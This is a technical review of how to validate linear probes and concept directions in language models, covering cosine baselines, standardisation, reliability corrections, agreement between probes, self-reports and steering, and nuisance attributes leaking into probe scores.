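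Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, measured the effect for mathematical concepts such as "group" and "tree" in four models. When Gangloff subtracted the same baseline texts to compute every vector, the average cosine between concepts was between 0.68 and 0.84. Subtracting the average over all the concepts instead, a step called centring, necessarily reduced the average cosine to zero. It also made the vectors much better at separating related concepts from unrelated ones, raising the AUROC from between 0.62 and 0.78 to at least 0.90 in every model.

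Centring works less well with only a few probes. If n concept directions are mutually orthogonal and equally long, subtracting their average gives every pair a cosine of −1/(n − 1). That is almost zero for Gangloff's 136 concepts. For four concepts, such as refusal, harmfulness, toxicity and bias, it is −0.33, and a team might conclude that unrelated concepts were opposites. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, found a similar reversal with directions for four emotions in a speech model, all built with neutral speech as the baseline. Removing the main direction the four shared changed the cosine between anger and happiness from 0.69 to −0.56.

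For a few concepts, a better solution is to give each its own matched baseline. A toxicity direction could come from comparing rude and polite versions of the same comments, and a harmfulness direction from comparing dangerous and safe requests on the same topics.

### What would random directions give?

Whether a cosine of 0.15 is small depends on the cosines expected between unrelated directions. If directions are equally likely to point anywhere in a space of d dimensions, their cosines average zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports standard deviations between 0.014 and 0.018 for three models. A cosine of 0.15 is then at least eight standard deviations from zero, but so is nearly any cosine between two directions derived from real activations.

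In *Matched-Null Testing of Word Embedding Geometry*, Quigley (2026) calls this comparison the isotropic null and considers it weak because it preserves only the size of the data. The stricter covariance-matched null draws random vectors from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the data, so they tend to point in the directions in which the data vary most. A third null shuffles the values of each coordinate separately across the texts, which preserves the spread of each coordinate but destroys the correlations between coordinates.

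How large the cosines become under the covariance-matched null depends largely on the participation ratio (PR), an estimate of how many dimensions the activations effectively use:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Here the λs are the eigenvalues of Σ, the variances along its principal axes. Four equal variances give a PR of 4, while variances of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.06. The cosine between two random vectors with covariance Σ is roughly 1/√PR in size (derived here from the formula). If all d variances are equal, this size is 1/√d, as in the isotropic null. If the PR is 15, the size is about 0.26.

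The methods note *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six measurements that failed during one research programme on refusal and moral judgment. Each returned a plausible number, when an obvious error would have been safer. One failed because a few dimensions, the individual numbers that make up an activation, vary far more than the rest. The first three columns of figures below describe activations in the content of the texts, and the last describes activations at the decision token.

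| Model | Variance in the largest dimension | 95th percentile of random cosines | PR before and after standardising | PR at the decision token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.4% | 0.26 | 43 → 94 | 14.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0.90 | 1.5 → 89 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 0.995 | 1.0 → 39 | 8.6 |

In Qwen, nearly every covariance-matched random direction points along the same very high-variance dimension, so random pairs look almost identical. Two distinct moral directions had a cosine of 0.90, which is below the 95th percentile for random pairs, although it would normally be taken as strong agreement.

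Dimensions with very large values also make cosines unstable. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared the direction from safe to unsafe prompts in four base models with the corresponding direction in models further trained from them. In one model family, the cosine between the two directions, calculated from raw activations, ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across eight overlapping training samples.

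Tsatsos also measured how far 38 control directions turned, each built from a label unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Distillation (further training on a stronger model's outputs) turned the safety direction by 30° to 35°, but it turned the control directions by similar amounts. A cosine of 0.82 between the old and new safety directions is therefore not evidence that safety in particular had changed. The old probes also still worked on the distilled models, where their AUROC differed by at most 0.011 from that on the original models.

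### Standardising and its limits

The usual fix is to standardise, dividing each number in the activation by its standard deviation before computing any angles. In the second example above, the probes' weights in the new units are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the cosine falls from 0.98 to 0, the same as the correlation. In Reblitz-Richardson's data, standardising raised the PR from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 in Llama. It did not change the conclusions for OLMo, which had no huge dimensions, and this is evidence that standardising did not itself create the results.

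But standardising equalises only the variances and leaves the correlations between dimensions unchanged. In the first example both variances are already 1, so the cosine stays at 0 even though the scores correlate at 0.8. Standardising can also erase real structure when a dimension varies widely because it carries something important.

Different corrections do not always agree. In one test, Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of the refusal direction lay in a "moral subspace", the space spanned by three directions built from moral texts. After standardising, the figure was 0.20 for refusal and 0.10 for the control directions. After removing the largest dimensions instead, the order reversed, with 0.21 for refusal and between 0.45 and 0.55 for the controls. When corrections disagree like this, Reblitz-Richardson advises changing the token or the prompt format, since no adjustment to the random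 comparison will resolve the disagreement.

Standardising activations can change which probe a team is describing. A team can express an existing probe in standardised units by multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of the corresponding activation, which leaves the scores unchanged. But if the team recomputes the difference of means from standardised activations, it in effect divides each weight by that standard deviation, which produces a different probe. The cosine between two recomputed directions therefore may not apply to the probes in use.

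### When the positive control fails

At the decision token, where researchers usually measure refusal, the activations vary in only about 9 to 15 effective dimensions (last column of the table). Standardising does not solve this problem. In OLMo, a huge dimension is not the cause, since the largest holds only 0.2% of the variance at that token.

Small samples produce low PR values, so a low PR needs checking before anyone relies on it. With n texts, the PR cannot exceed n − 1. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, found a strong bias in small samples and proposed a corrected estimator. Because of this sample-size problem, Reblitz-Richardson compared each PR with the PR of the same activations after shuffling each number separately. At the decision tokens, the PR was only 4% to 8% of the shuffled value.

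As a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson measured what fraction of the length of each of the three moral directions lay in the space spanned by the other two. A working measure should give a high value, because all three directions concern morality. At OLMo's decision token, the values were between 0.40 and 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions (0.557). A low value for a refusal direction at this token therefore would not show that refusal is unrelated to morality, because the moral directions also have low values. After standardising, the random level was still 0.52.

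The control is more informative than the PR alone. In GPT-OSS-20B the decision token was also narrow, but the moral directions reached 0.53 against a random level of 0.48, so the measure could still discriminate to some extent. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that a rule based only on the PR would have wrongly rejected this token. This evidence comes from one programme and four models, and each failure appeared in only one or two of the models.

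Reblitz-Richardson considers it safe to take the cosine between two directions that both come from the decision token. The companion paper *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a cosine of 0.10 between refusal and moral judgment in OLMo, where the 95th percentile for random pairs was 0.41. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as active separation, which seems too strong. If the random cosines roughly follow a bell curve around zero, about a third of random pairs would be at least as close to a right angle (calculated here from the published percentile). The result is evidence against strong alignment between refusal and moral judgment, but two directions with no special relationship could easily produce it.

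### Noise in the directions

A direction is an estimate from a limited number of texts, and noise in two such estimates lowers the cosine between them, just as noise lowers correlations. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) shows that the sampling variance of a difference of means shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of randomly sampled texts. Suppose the true difference between two classes has a squared length of 4, and the variances of the activation's components sum to 100 within each class. With 50 texts per class, the noise has an expected squared length of 100/50 + 100/50 = 4. Two directions for the same concept, built from separate samples, would then have a cosine of about 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5. With 400 texts per class, the cosine would be about 0.89.

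To estimate this reliability, a researcher can split the texts into random halves, build a direction from each half and take the cosine r between the two directions. Because the full sample is twice as large as each half, the Spearman-Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), gives the reliability of the direction built from all the texts. For example, a half-sample cosine of 0.5 gives a reliability of 0.67. Spearman's correction for attenuation then works as it does for correlations.

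The companion paper applies this correction to a comparison of refusal before and after safety training. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests in OLMo's base model had a cosine of 0.155 with the refusal direction in the finished chat model. Over 200 random splits of 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts, both directions had a reliability of 0.99. The correction raised the cosine only to 0.156 (0.157 if calculated from the rounded reliabilities), so noise does not explain the low value. With reliabilities of 0.5, the same observed cosine would have been corrected to 0.31.

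If two directions are computed by subtracting the same sample of baseline texts, they share its sampling error, which inflates both the observed and the corrected cosine. Using separate samples avoids this, but the cosine is still affected if both samples contain the same kind of text.

How the researcher splits the data also matters. Comparing directions from random halves of one dataset shows whether more prompts of the same kind would give the same direction. Kuli split the data by speaker instead. Happiness directions from two separate groups of speakers had a cosine of 0.60, and a happiness direction from one group had a cosine of 0.59 with a surprise direction from the other. Across speaker groups, happiness and surprise directions were therefore about as similar as two happiness directions. Cosines were higher when the directions came from the same speakers, and Kuli attributes about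 a third of the apparent similarity between emotions to the shared voices.

But a probe trained to tell happy speech from surprised speech at the same layer was right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's activations distinguished the two emotions even though the directions from neutral speech to each emotion barely differed. A high cosine between two directions therefore doesn't rule out separate representations of the two concepts.

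### What a reported cosine must come with

The cosine of 0.155 between the base model's direction and the later refusal direction is about 13 times the average size for isotropic random directions (0.012). It is about twice the 95th percentile of a covariance-matched comparison (0.070). It is also far below 0.999, the cosine that the moral subspace had reached with its fully trained form by the end of pretraining. An author could call it strong, weak or negligible by choosing one of these comparisons, so readers need to see more than one. A reported cosine should come with:

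- the model, layer and token, and whether the authors standardised the activations
- the positive and negative texts behind each direction, including any shared baseline
- the reliability of each direction, and how the authors split the data to estimate it
- the cosines that covariance-matched random directions reach, and those that two directions for the same concept reach
- the correlation between the two probes' scores on a named set of texts, both overall and within each class

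A low cosine between two directions can be poor evidence that the probes differ. Suppose a team reports a cosine of 0.30 between its refusal and harmfulness directions (all numbers here are illustrative), which on its own would suggest two fairly distinct probes. Correcting for reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 raises it to 0.35. The 95th percentile for random pairs is 0.41, and two harmfulness directions from different datasets have a cosine of only 0.45. Across 1,000 conversations, the refusal and harmfulness scores have a correlation of 0.65. A team deciding whether to run both probes should give more weight to that correlation than to the cosine.

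## Do different ways of measuring the same concept agree?

A low correlation between two probes is evidence that they measure different concepts only if each probe measures its intended concept. Suppose a harmfulness probe and a toxicity probe correlate at 0.15 across a set of conversations. If the harmfulness probe also correlates at 0.70 with an output classifier for harmfulness, the low correlation with the toxicity probe suggests that the harmfulness probe measures something other than toxicity. If it correlates at only 0.10 with that classifier, the low correlation with the toxicity probe is not evidence of this, because a probe that returned random numbers would have low correlations with everything.

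### Probes and self-reports

The published study closest to a multitrait-multimethod design is *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026), which is about moods. It measured wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user.

One method was a linear probe. For wellbeing, each model answered neutral questions once under instructions to be happy and once under instructions to be sad. The probe's direction was the difference between the mean activations under the two instructions, with each component divided by its variance within the two groups. The other method was self-report. After every turn, the researchers asked the model to rate, for example, how happy it was from 0 to 9, then removed the question before the conversation continued. The rating was the average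 of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave to each.

If the ratings and the probes measured the same four concepts, the wellbeing rating should follow the wellbeing probe more closely than it follows the other three. Across the 32 combinations of model and concept, a rating was most strongly associated with its own concept's probe in 9 and least strongly in 10. When the researchers randomly shuffled the probes among the concepts, the "own" probe came first in 8. In Llama 3.1 8B, the wellbeing rating rose by 0.77 standard deviations for each standard deviation of the interest probe, but by only 0.10 for the wellbeing probe. Comparing the strengths of the associations gave a slightly more favourable result. On average, a rating's association with its own probe was 0.08 weaker than its association with the strongest of the other probes, compared with 0.15 weaker after shuffling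 (p = 0.013).

The four probes differed from one another. The cosines between their directions ranged from −0.45 to 0.54, with a median absolute value of 0.26. The correlations between their scores at the start of the answer ranged from −0.85 to 0.79, with a median absolute value of 0.15. The cosines explained about 3% of the variation in how strongly ratings followed other concepts' probes, and the score correlations explained about 11%.

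The ratings overlapped in a way that the probes did not, as the average correlations over the eight models show:

| Pair of concepts | Ratings | Probes before the question | Probes after the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing and interest | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Wellbeing and focus | 0.42 | −0.05 | 0.16 |
| Interest and focus | 0.44 | −0.02 | 0.24 |
| Wellbeing and impulsivity | 0.10 | −0.25 | −0.26 |
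| Interest and impulsivity | 0.11 | −0.53 | −0.17 |
| Focus and impulsivity | −0.03 | −0.27 | −0.14 |

The focus rating correlated at 0.42 and 0.44 with two other ratings, but its association with the focus probe was only 0.09. It therefore fails the third Campbell-Fiske criterion by a wide margin. (This comparison is made here from the published figures. The 0.09 is a regression slope in standard deviations, which is not quite a correlation, but the gap is probably too large for that to matter.)

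The self-reports look more at fault than the probes here, though the disagreement alone doesn't show this. The probes passed two separate checks. When the researchers steered along a probe's direction, a judge model picked the response steered towards the intended mood 63% to 97% of the time. In all 32 cases, the probes also scored responses higher when they were written under an instruction to show one end of a concept (such as happy) than the other (such as sad), and 31 of these differences were significant. In a further analysis, the researchers read each probe at the first token of a reply and as an average over the reply. In 23 of 32 cases, the first-token score correlated most strongly with the same probe's average. This tests reliability more than convergent validity, since both readings use the same probe.

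### How the question changes the score

Ratings also agreed more with their probes when the researchers read the probes later. The average association between a rating and its own probe ranged from 0.02 to 0.11 across the four concepts before the rating question, and from 0.09 to 0.33 at the first token of the answer. Over all 32 cases, the probe explained 1.0% of the rating's variance before the question and 8.4% after it. However, the later reading comes from the same computation that produces the rating, so it may partly reflect the number the model is about to give.

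The rating question moved the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from their level at the start of an ordinary reply. A question about the length of the last response moved them just as far. Scores at the start of consecutive ordinary replies had a median correlation of 0.50, but the score after the rating question correlated at only 0.12 with the score at the next ordinary reply. A safety monitor that asks the model whether a request is harmful and then reads the activations at the answer could have the same problem.

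Steering along a probe's direction moved the rating the expected way in 25 of the 32 cases and the wrong way in two. The average difference between steering up and steering down ranged from 0.9 to 2.1 points, depending on the concept. This is evidence that the models use these directions to produce ratings, but a comparison with random directions weakens it. Martorell and Bianchi also steered two small Llama models along 20 random directions of the same length. The probe's direction had a larger effect than all 20 in only four of eight cases, and in the smallest model a random direction moved a rating by as much as 3.96 points.

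Larger models were no better at matching ratings to the right probes. But self-reports of mood are probably a worse method than the output classifiers available for harmfulness and toxicity, so safety probes might do better on the same test.

### Different recipes and different layers

Methods that have more in common tend to agree better. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares difference-of-means directions with logistic regression directions. For compassion, the average cosine similarity across layers was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where the honest and dishonest texts were harder to separate. When the texts overlap like this, logistic regression shifts its direction to classify them better. Two methods applied to the same activations ought to agree, so these high values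 are only weak evidence of convergent validity.

Directions from different layers are much less alike. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, trained toxicity probes by logistic regression at several layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Neighbouring layers had moderately similar directions, but most pairs of layers had cosines below 0.5. Early layers differed most, and late layers were more consistent. They concluded that no single direction represents toxicity throughout the model, and they used a separate direction for each of nine layers when training models to be less toxic.

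That precaution makes sense for anyone who wants to change the model. But low cosine similarity between the probes doesn't mean they disagree about which texts are toxic, because a later layer can hold the same information along a different direction.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real and invented places, such as the capital of "Norlandia". It built one direction from the difference of means and another by contrasting the model's output weights for cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", with those for confident ones, such as "The". Both directions separated real places from invented ones almost perfectly, although the cosine between them was 0.11.

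### What drives the score and what drives the output

A probe and the model's own behavior can also be treated as two methods. If they measure the same concept, the same internal features should matter to both. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this with a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer factual questions falsely. With a sparse autoencoder, they rewrote the probe's score as

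w · x ≈ Σ fᵢ (w · dᵢ)

where fᵢ is the amount of feature i and dᵢ its direction. They ranked the features by the size of w · dᵢ, and again by how strongly a small change in each feature affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". The top 100 features on the two lists had 12 in common, when chance would give fewer than one.

Removing features on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The gap between the first two groups was smaller when the researchers chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing features on both lists then changed 12.2% of answers, and removing the probe-only features changed 8.5%.

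Part of the mismatch comes from the ranking method. A feature can be closely aligned with the probe but contribute nothing to its score because it is rarely active on these texts. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, removing the top 16 features changed 17.6% of answers, while removing the 16 most closely aligned features changed 6.1%. An SAE feature and a probe can also differ because the probe combines many features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), which studied whether models recognise unanswerable questions, reports that larger groups of SAE features were more similar to the linear probe.

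Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, found a sharper separation for toxicity. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but approximate what a layer computes, to trace which features contributed to a probe's score and which contributed to the next token. They then removed different groups of features from Gemma-2-2B:

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
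|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Those behind the probe score only | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Those behind the next token only | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Those behind both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Some separation was inevitable, because the researchers chose features that mattered to one outcome but not the other. The more serious limitation is that a token can change without changing how toxic the reply is. For example, a model might complete a report about a quoted insult with "deleted" instead of "removed". The toxicity result held in Llama-3.2-1B, but removing the features behind only the truthfulness probe barely changed that probe's score.

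### Detecting, steering and removing

A direction that detects a concept well may work badly when a team adds it to steer the model or removes it to suppress the concept. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and only the first affects behavior, while the second reflects how formal the prompt is. If most of the positive training texts are also formal, the probe's direction might be (0.6, 0.8), which would detect the behavior in similar texts. Adding this direction with a strength of 5 to the activation (5, 0) gives (8, 4), which raises the first number by 3. But removing the direction from (5, 0) gives (3.2, −2.4), which leaves 64% of the first number in place. Steering can therefore succeed with a partly wrong direction, while removal is a better test of whether the model depends on that direction.

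In the experiment with invented places, the difference-of-means direction detected them perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less and invent more. The direction built from cautious words cut invented answers from about 70% to 40%. An SAE feature that fired on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones had no effect on refusals, even at 50 times its normal strength. Galeone and colleagues built the refusal direction from the output weights of refusal words, and its cosines with the two detection directions were 0.12 and −0.06.

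Those low cosines do not by themselves explain the failed steering, because the cosine did not predict which behaviors the researchers could steer. In the same study, a single direction both detected and controlled whether the model wrapped its answers in code formatting, even though it was nearly at right angles to the difference-of-means direction for the same behavior.

Steering can also work when decoding fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies directions that make a model perform a simple task. Some worked even though the logit lens, which translates activations through the model's own output weights, could not recover the right answer from any layer. A small nonlinear probe recovered the answer in five of ten such cases, so the logit lens sometimes missed answers that were present in the activations.

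Refusal may be one of the easier cases for agreement between probing and steering. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) contrasts refusal with failures on medical tasks, which probes detect but steering does not correct. Comparing directions also requires equal steering strengths. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* scales every direction so that one unit of steering equals the gap between the two class averages.

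### Could the measures reflect stages of one process?

One possible defence of the probes is that these measures disagree because they capture one process at different points. A model may first detect abuse, then select a type of response, and only then select a word. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) supports this account for multimodal models. Steering usually worked best in layers before the one where probes were most accurate, and the model selected its output word in still later layers. In one model, MiniCPM, the best layer for steering came late. For refusal, *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the relevant features were most active on the chat-format tokens at the end of the prompt, and suggests that harmful words earlier in the prompt trigger them.

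Stages could also explain why toxicity directions change from layer to layer. Palit and colleagues found that two features in the first layer, which respond to slurs, expletives and insults about intelligence, already accounted for much of the toxicity score. From the early middle layers on, neighbouring layers shared about 90% of the features behind a probe's score. That figure comes from one prompt per concept, and the low cosines were measured in a different model, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

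The explanation that two measures capture different stages of one process needs to make predictions, or it could account for any disagreement. If it is right, texts that score high on the earlier measure should usually score high on the later one, and changing the earlier stage should change the later one. Martorell and Bianchi ran a test of this kind in Llama 3.2 3B by steering only before the rating question. The probe scores over the preceding reply moved by 9 to 16 standard deviations, but the ratings of wellbeing, interest and impulsivity moved by at most 0.04 points. The focus rating moved by 0.81 points, compared with 2.75 when the steering continued through the answer. So for three of the four concepts, the rating does not look like a later stage of the state that the probe measured before the question.

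### When the behavioral yardstick is mixed

Researchers often settle such disagreements by checking which measure better predicts behavior, but a behavioral score may combine several constructs. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) audited the HarmBench results in HELM Safety, a public comparison of language models, to see whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain which of 81 models passed which of 398 items. Two language models had judged the answers, and the researchers counted an answer as a pass only if both gave it a perfect score.

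They used item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. In its basic form, the probability that a model passes an item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates able models from less able ones. Two groups of items can therefore have very different pass rates and still measure one ability. The question is whether predictions improve when each model has several values of θ.

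Using separate abilities for direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text predicted results better than using a single ability. The researchers hid 20% of the results and measured the error in predicting them by log-loss, where lower is better. The version with three abilities scored 0.258, while the best version with one scored 0.322. The abilities for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785, but the copyright ability correlated at only 0.451 with the direct one and 0.603 with the contextual one. This is probably because a model can reproduce a protected text only if it has memorised it, whatever its tendency to refuse.

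The evidence for separating direct from contextual requests is weaker. Without the copyright items, using two abilities instead of one improved the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. If the 81 models were independent, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.785 would have an upper limit of about 0.86 (calculated here), which Rönkkö and Cho would class as a marginal problem. But many of the models come from the same developers, so the real uncertainty is larger.

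The mixture also affected comparisons between companies. Among OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall ability, 13 items showed a difference between the developers. When Stewart and colleagues matched the models separately on each of the three abilities, only one item did. The pooled score may have created most of the differences, although the separate matching could have hidden real ones.

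These abilities describe differences between models, while a probe usually has to distinguish prompts within one model. But the copyright items would also distort a probe's evaluation, because a model that never memorised a song can pass by failing to reproduce it, without refusing. A good refusal probe would give that reply a low score, and a team that treated every HarmBench pass as a refusal would count it as an error.

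## Can an accurate probe be measuring the wrong thing?

In HarmBench, a model could pass either by refusing to reproduce a text or by never having memorised it. A probe's score can also mix two properties, even when every label is correct and the probe ranks every text perfectly.

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows this with a short argument. Let T be 1 for a text that has the target property and 0 for a text that lacks it. Let N be 1 or 0 in the same way for a nuisance attribute, a property other than the target that the score may also follow. Now compare two scores:

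s₁ = T

s₂ = T + αN, where 0 < α < 1

Under s₂, every text with the target property scores at least 1, and every text without it scores at most α, which is below 1. Both scores therefore rank all the positives above all the negatives, and both have an AUROC of 1. But only s₂ changes when N changes and T stays the same. In this illustrative case, T is harmfulness, N is whether the request concerns weapons, and α is 0.5:

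| Request | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, another topic | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless, weapons | 0 | 0.5 |
| Harmful, another topic | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful, weapons | 1 | 1.5 |

s₂ is as good as s₁ for blocking harmful requests, because any threshold between 0.5 and 1 separates them from harmless ones. It is worse for measuring how harmful a month's traffic was, because its average rises when more users ask about medieval swords, even if nobody asks for anything harmful. If the four kinds of request are equally common, s₂ has a correlation of 0.45 with the weapons topic, while s₁ has none.

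### Holding the target fixed

To detect this kind of dependence, Klein first holds the target fixed. Among the harmless texts alone, how well does the score separate weapons from other topics? The answer is an AUROC, and its distance from 0.5 shows how much the score depends on the topic. Averaging that distance over the harmless and the harmful texts gives

Leak = ½ Σₜ |AUROC(s → N, given T = t) − 0.5|

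Leak is 0 for s₁ and 0.5, its maximum, for s₂. It would also be 0.5 if α were only 0.01, because AUROC ignores the size of a difference. The second measure therefore uses edits that change N and leave T alone:

CF_N = (average change in score when N flips) / (average score gap between T = 1 and T = 0)

Klein calculates the gap on texts where T and N are uncorrelated. For s₂, CF_N equals α. A value of 1 means flipping the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the target would. The sign is positive when the score moves in the direction expected from the training data.

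Such edits are hard to make because changing one thing in a sentence often changes another. Klein used two language models as judges and kept an edit only if both found that it had left the target unchanged. In one setting 93% of the edits passed, and in another 41% did. For comparison, Klein measured how much the scores changed when a neutral word was replaced with a synonym.

### Equally accurate probes

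Klein applied these measures to Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B in four settings. In one, the target was whether a restaurant review praised the service, and the nuisance was whether it praised the food. In another, the target was whether a biography described a surgeon or a nurse, and the nuisance was the person's gender. The other two used Amazon reviews, with negative sentiment as the target and either negation ("not", "never") or first-person wording as the nuisance. In each setting, Klein trained 70 ordinary linear probes, which differed in layer and fitting method, on samples in which the target and nuisance agreed in 50%, 70% or 90% of the texts.

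The table covers probes trained at 90% agreement whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to that of the best probe, within a margin of 0.01.

| Target and nuisance | Best AUROC (Qwen, Gemma) | CF_N, Qwen | CF_N, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | 0.966, 0.979 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Occupation and gender | 0.998, 0.998 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Sentiment and first person | 0.993, 0.994 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
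| Sentiment and negation | 0.992, 0.994 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

In Qwen, rewriting only the remarks about food moved the "service" score at least half the way from bad service to good. For the biographies, 65 of the 70 probes were equally accurate, but changing the pronouns, gendered nouns and first name moved some probes' scores more than four times as far as others'. Choosing among those 65 by AUROC would therefore leave gender sensitivity more or less to chance. Across the settings, the rank correlation between AUROC and CF_N ranged from −0.61 to 0.38, so a higher AUROC did not reliably indicate that a probe was less sensitive to unrelated attributes.

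Checking that a probe responds to its own target does not rule out that it responds to something else, either. When the edits changed the service remarks instead, every near-best restaurant probe moved by 0.84 to 1.19 of the class gap, as it should. But the same probes' food sensitivities ranged from −0.10 to 0.89. In psychologists' terms, all of them had good evidence of convergent validity, which does not show whether they have discriminant validity.

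### Why correlated labels produce overlapping probes

Suppose the target adds a vector u to the activation and the nuisance adds a vector v, and let ρ be the share of training texts in which T and N agree. If both classes are equally common, the difference of means is

w = u + (2ρ − 1)v

The second term is zero at ρ = 0.5 and 0.8v at ρ = 0.9. If u and v are orthogonal and equal in length, CF_N is 0.8 at ρ = 0.9 (derived here). Klein's simulation, which added random noise, gave about 0.75.

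If a team trains a probe for N on the same texts, the same formula gives its direction as v + (2ρ − 1)u. With k = 2ρ − 1, the cosine between the two probes is 2k / (1 + k²), which is 0.69 at ρ = 0.7 and 0.98 at ρ = 0.9, even though the concepts are at right angles (also derived here). Correlated labels can thus make probes for unrelated concepts almost identical, much as a shared baseline can. Refusal and harmfulness probes trained on prompts where the model refuses nearly every harmful request should therefore have very similar directions, however the model represents the two concepts.

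Klein's experiments support this account. When T and N were uncorrelated in the training data, near-best probes had a CF_N within 0.08 of zero for the biographies and both sets of Amazon reviews. The Amazon results also indicate that the probes learned which features went with the label in their training sample, not in ordinary usage. People write in the first person about equally often in negative reviews (66%) and positive ones (68%), whereas negation is much more common in negative reviews. But when Klein forced the same 90% agreement on both features, the median CF_N was 0.12 to 0.17 for first-person wording and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation.

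Even with balanced data, the restaurant probes in Qwen had CF_N values between 0.02 and 0.28. This is probably because u and v are not orthogonal there, since the service and food directions had cosines of 0.65 to 0.83. With ρ = 0.5, the difference of means is u, so adding v still moves its score by u · v. This overlap affected logistic regression much less.

An agreement of 90% is realistic, since 85% of the surgeons in the biographies are men and 91% of the nurses are women. For toxicity, Klein used Civil Comments, and the nuisance was whether a comment mentions Muslims or LGBTQ people. At 90% agreement, the best probes reached AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.94, and swapping the identity terms moved near-best scores by 0.24 to 0.50 of the class gap. The judges rejected most of these swaps because changing the group often changes the claim, so Klein reports the experiment only in an appendix.

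A second result for toxicity does not rely on edits. Klein tested the probes only on comments where the target and the nuisance disagree, and their AUROC fell to between 0.29 and 0.43, meaning they usually ranked harmless comments about Muslims or LGBTQ people above toxic comments that mentioned neither. Training on data where the target and the nuisance were uncorrelated raised this AUROC to at least 0.81. The headline AUROC dropped to 0.83 and 0.84, partly because identity no longer helped to predict the label in the test set, so a team comparing only headline figures would have kept the worse probe.

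Correlations have a similar effect outside language models. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) audited image classifiers whose true dependence on each attribute was known. As the correlation between attributes the classifiers used and those they didn't rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to the unused attributes grew by a factor of 8 to 12.

### Choosing and training cleaner probes

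A team with nuisance labels can choose a better probe without writing any edits. Klein chose the probe with the highest AUROC on development texts where T and N disagree, instead of the highest AUROC overall. For Qwen at 90% agreement, this rule lowered CF_N from 0.69 to 0.54 on the restaurant reviews and reduced AUROC by 0.012. On the biographies, it lowered CF_N from 0.22 to 0.13 and reduced AUROC by 0.001.

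The gains were larger when the candidates included probes from which Klein had first removed the nuisance direction. CF_N then fell to 0.34 and 0.03, while AUROC dropped by 0.007 and 0.002. For toxicity, CF_N fell from 0.43 to 0.15, with a larger AUROC drop of 0.034. Passing the test on disagreeing texts still does not prove that a probe is clean, because a score of −N also passes it perfectly, as does s₂.

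Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, change the training instead. Their method, Context-Aided Representation Extraction (CARE), gives each text the score

s(x) = w₀ · x + w_z · x + b

where z is the text's context, such as its prompt style. The direction w₀ is common to all contexts, and each w_z is at right angles to it. Training fits them together, and afterwards a team can use w₀ alone, without knowing the context.

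In the main safety test, the label was whether a prompt was harmful, and the style was either a plain request or an "adversarial" one framed as role-play or a hypothetical. In training, 95% of the harmful prompts were adversarial and 95% of the harmless ones were plain. Karlekar and colleagues then removed or reversed that link. The accuracies for Gemma-2B were:

| Direction | Link as in training | No link | Link reversed |
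|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 94.7% | 69.3% | 44.0% |
| Logistic regression | 94.5% | 70.8% | 46.5% |
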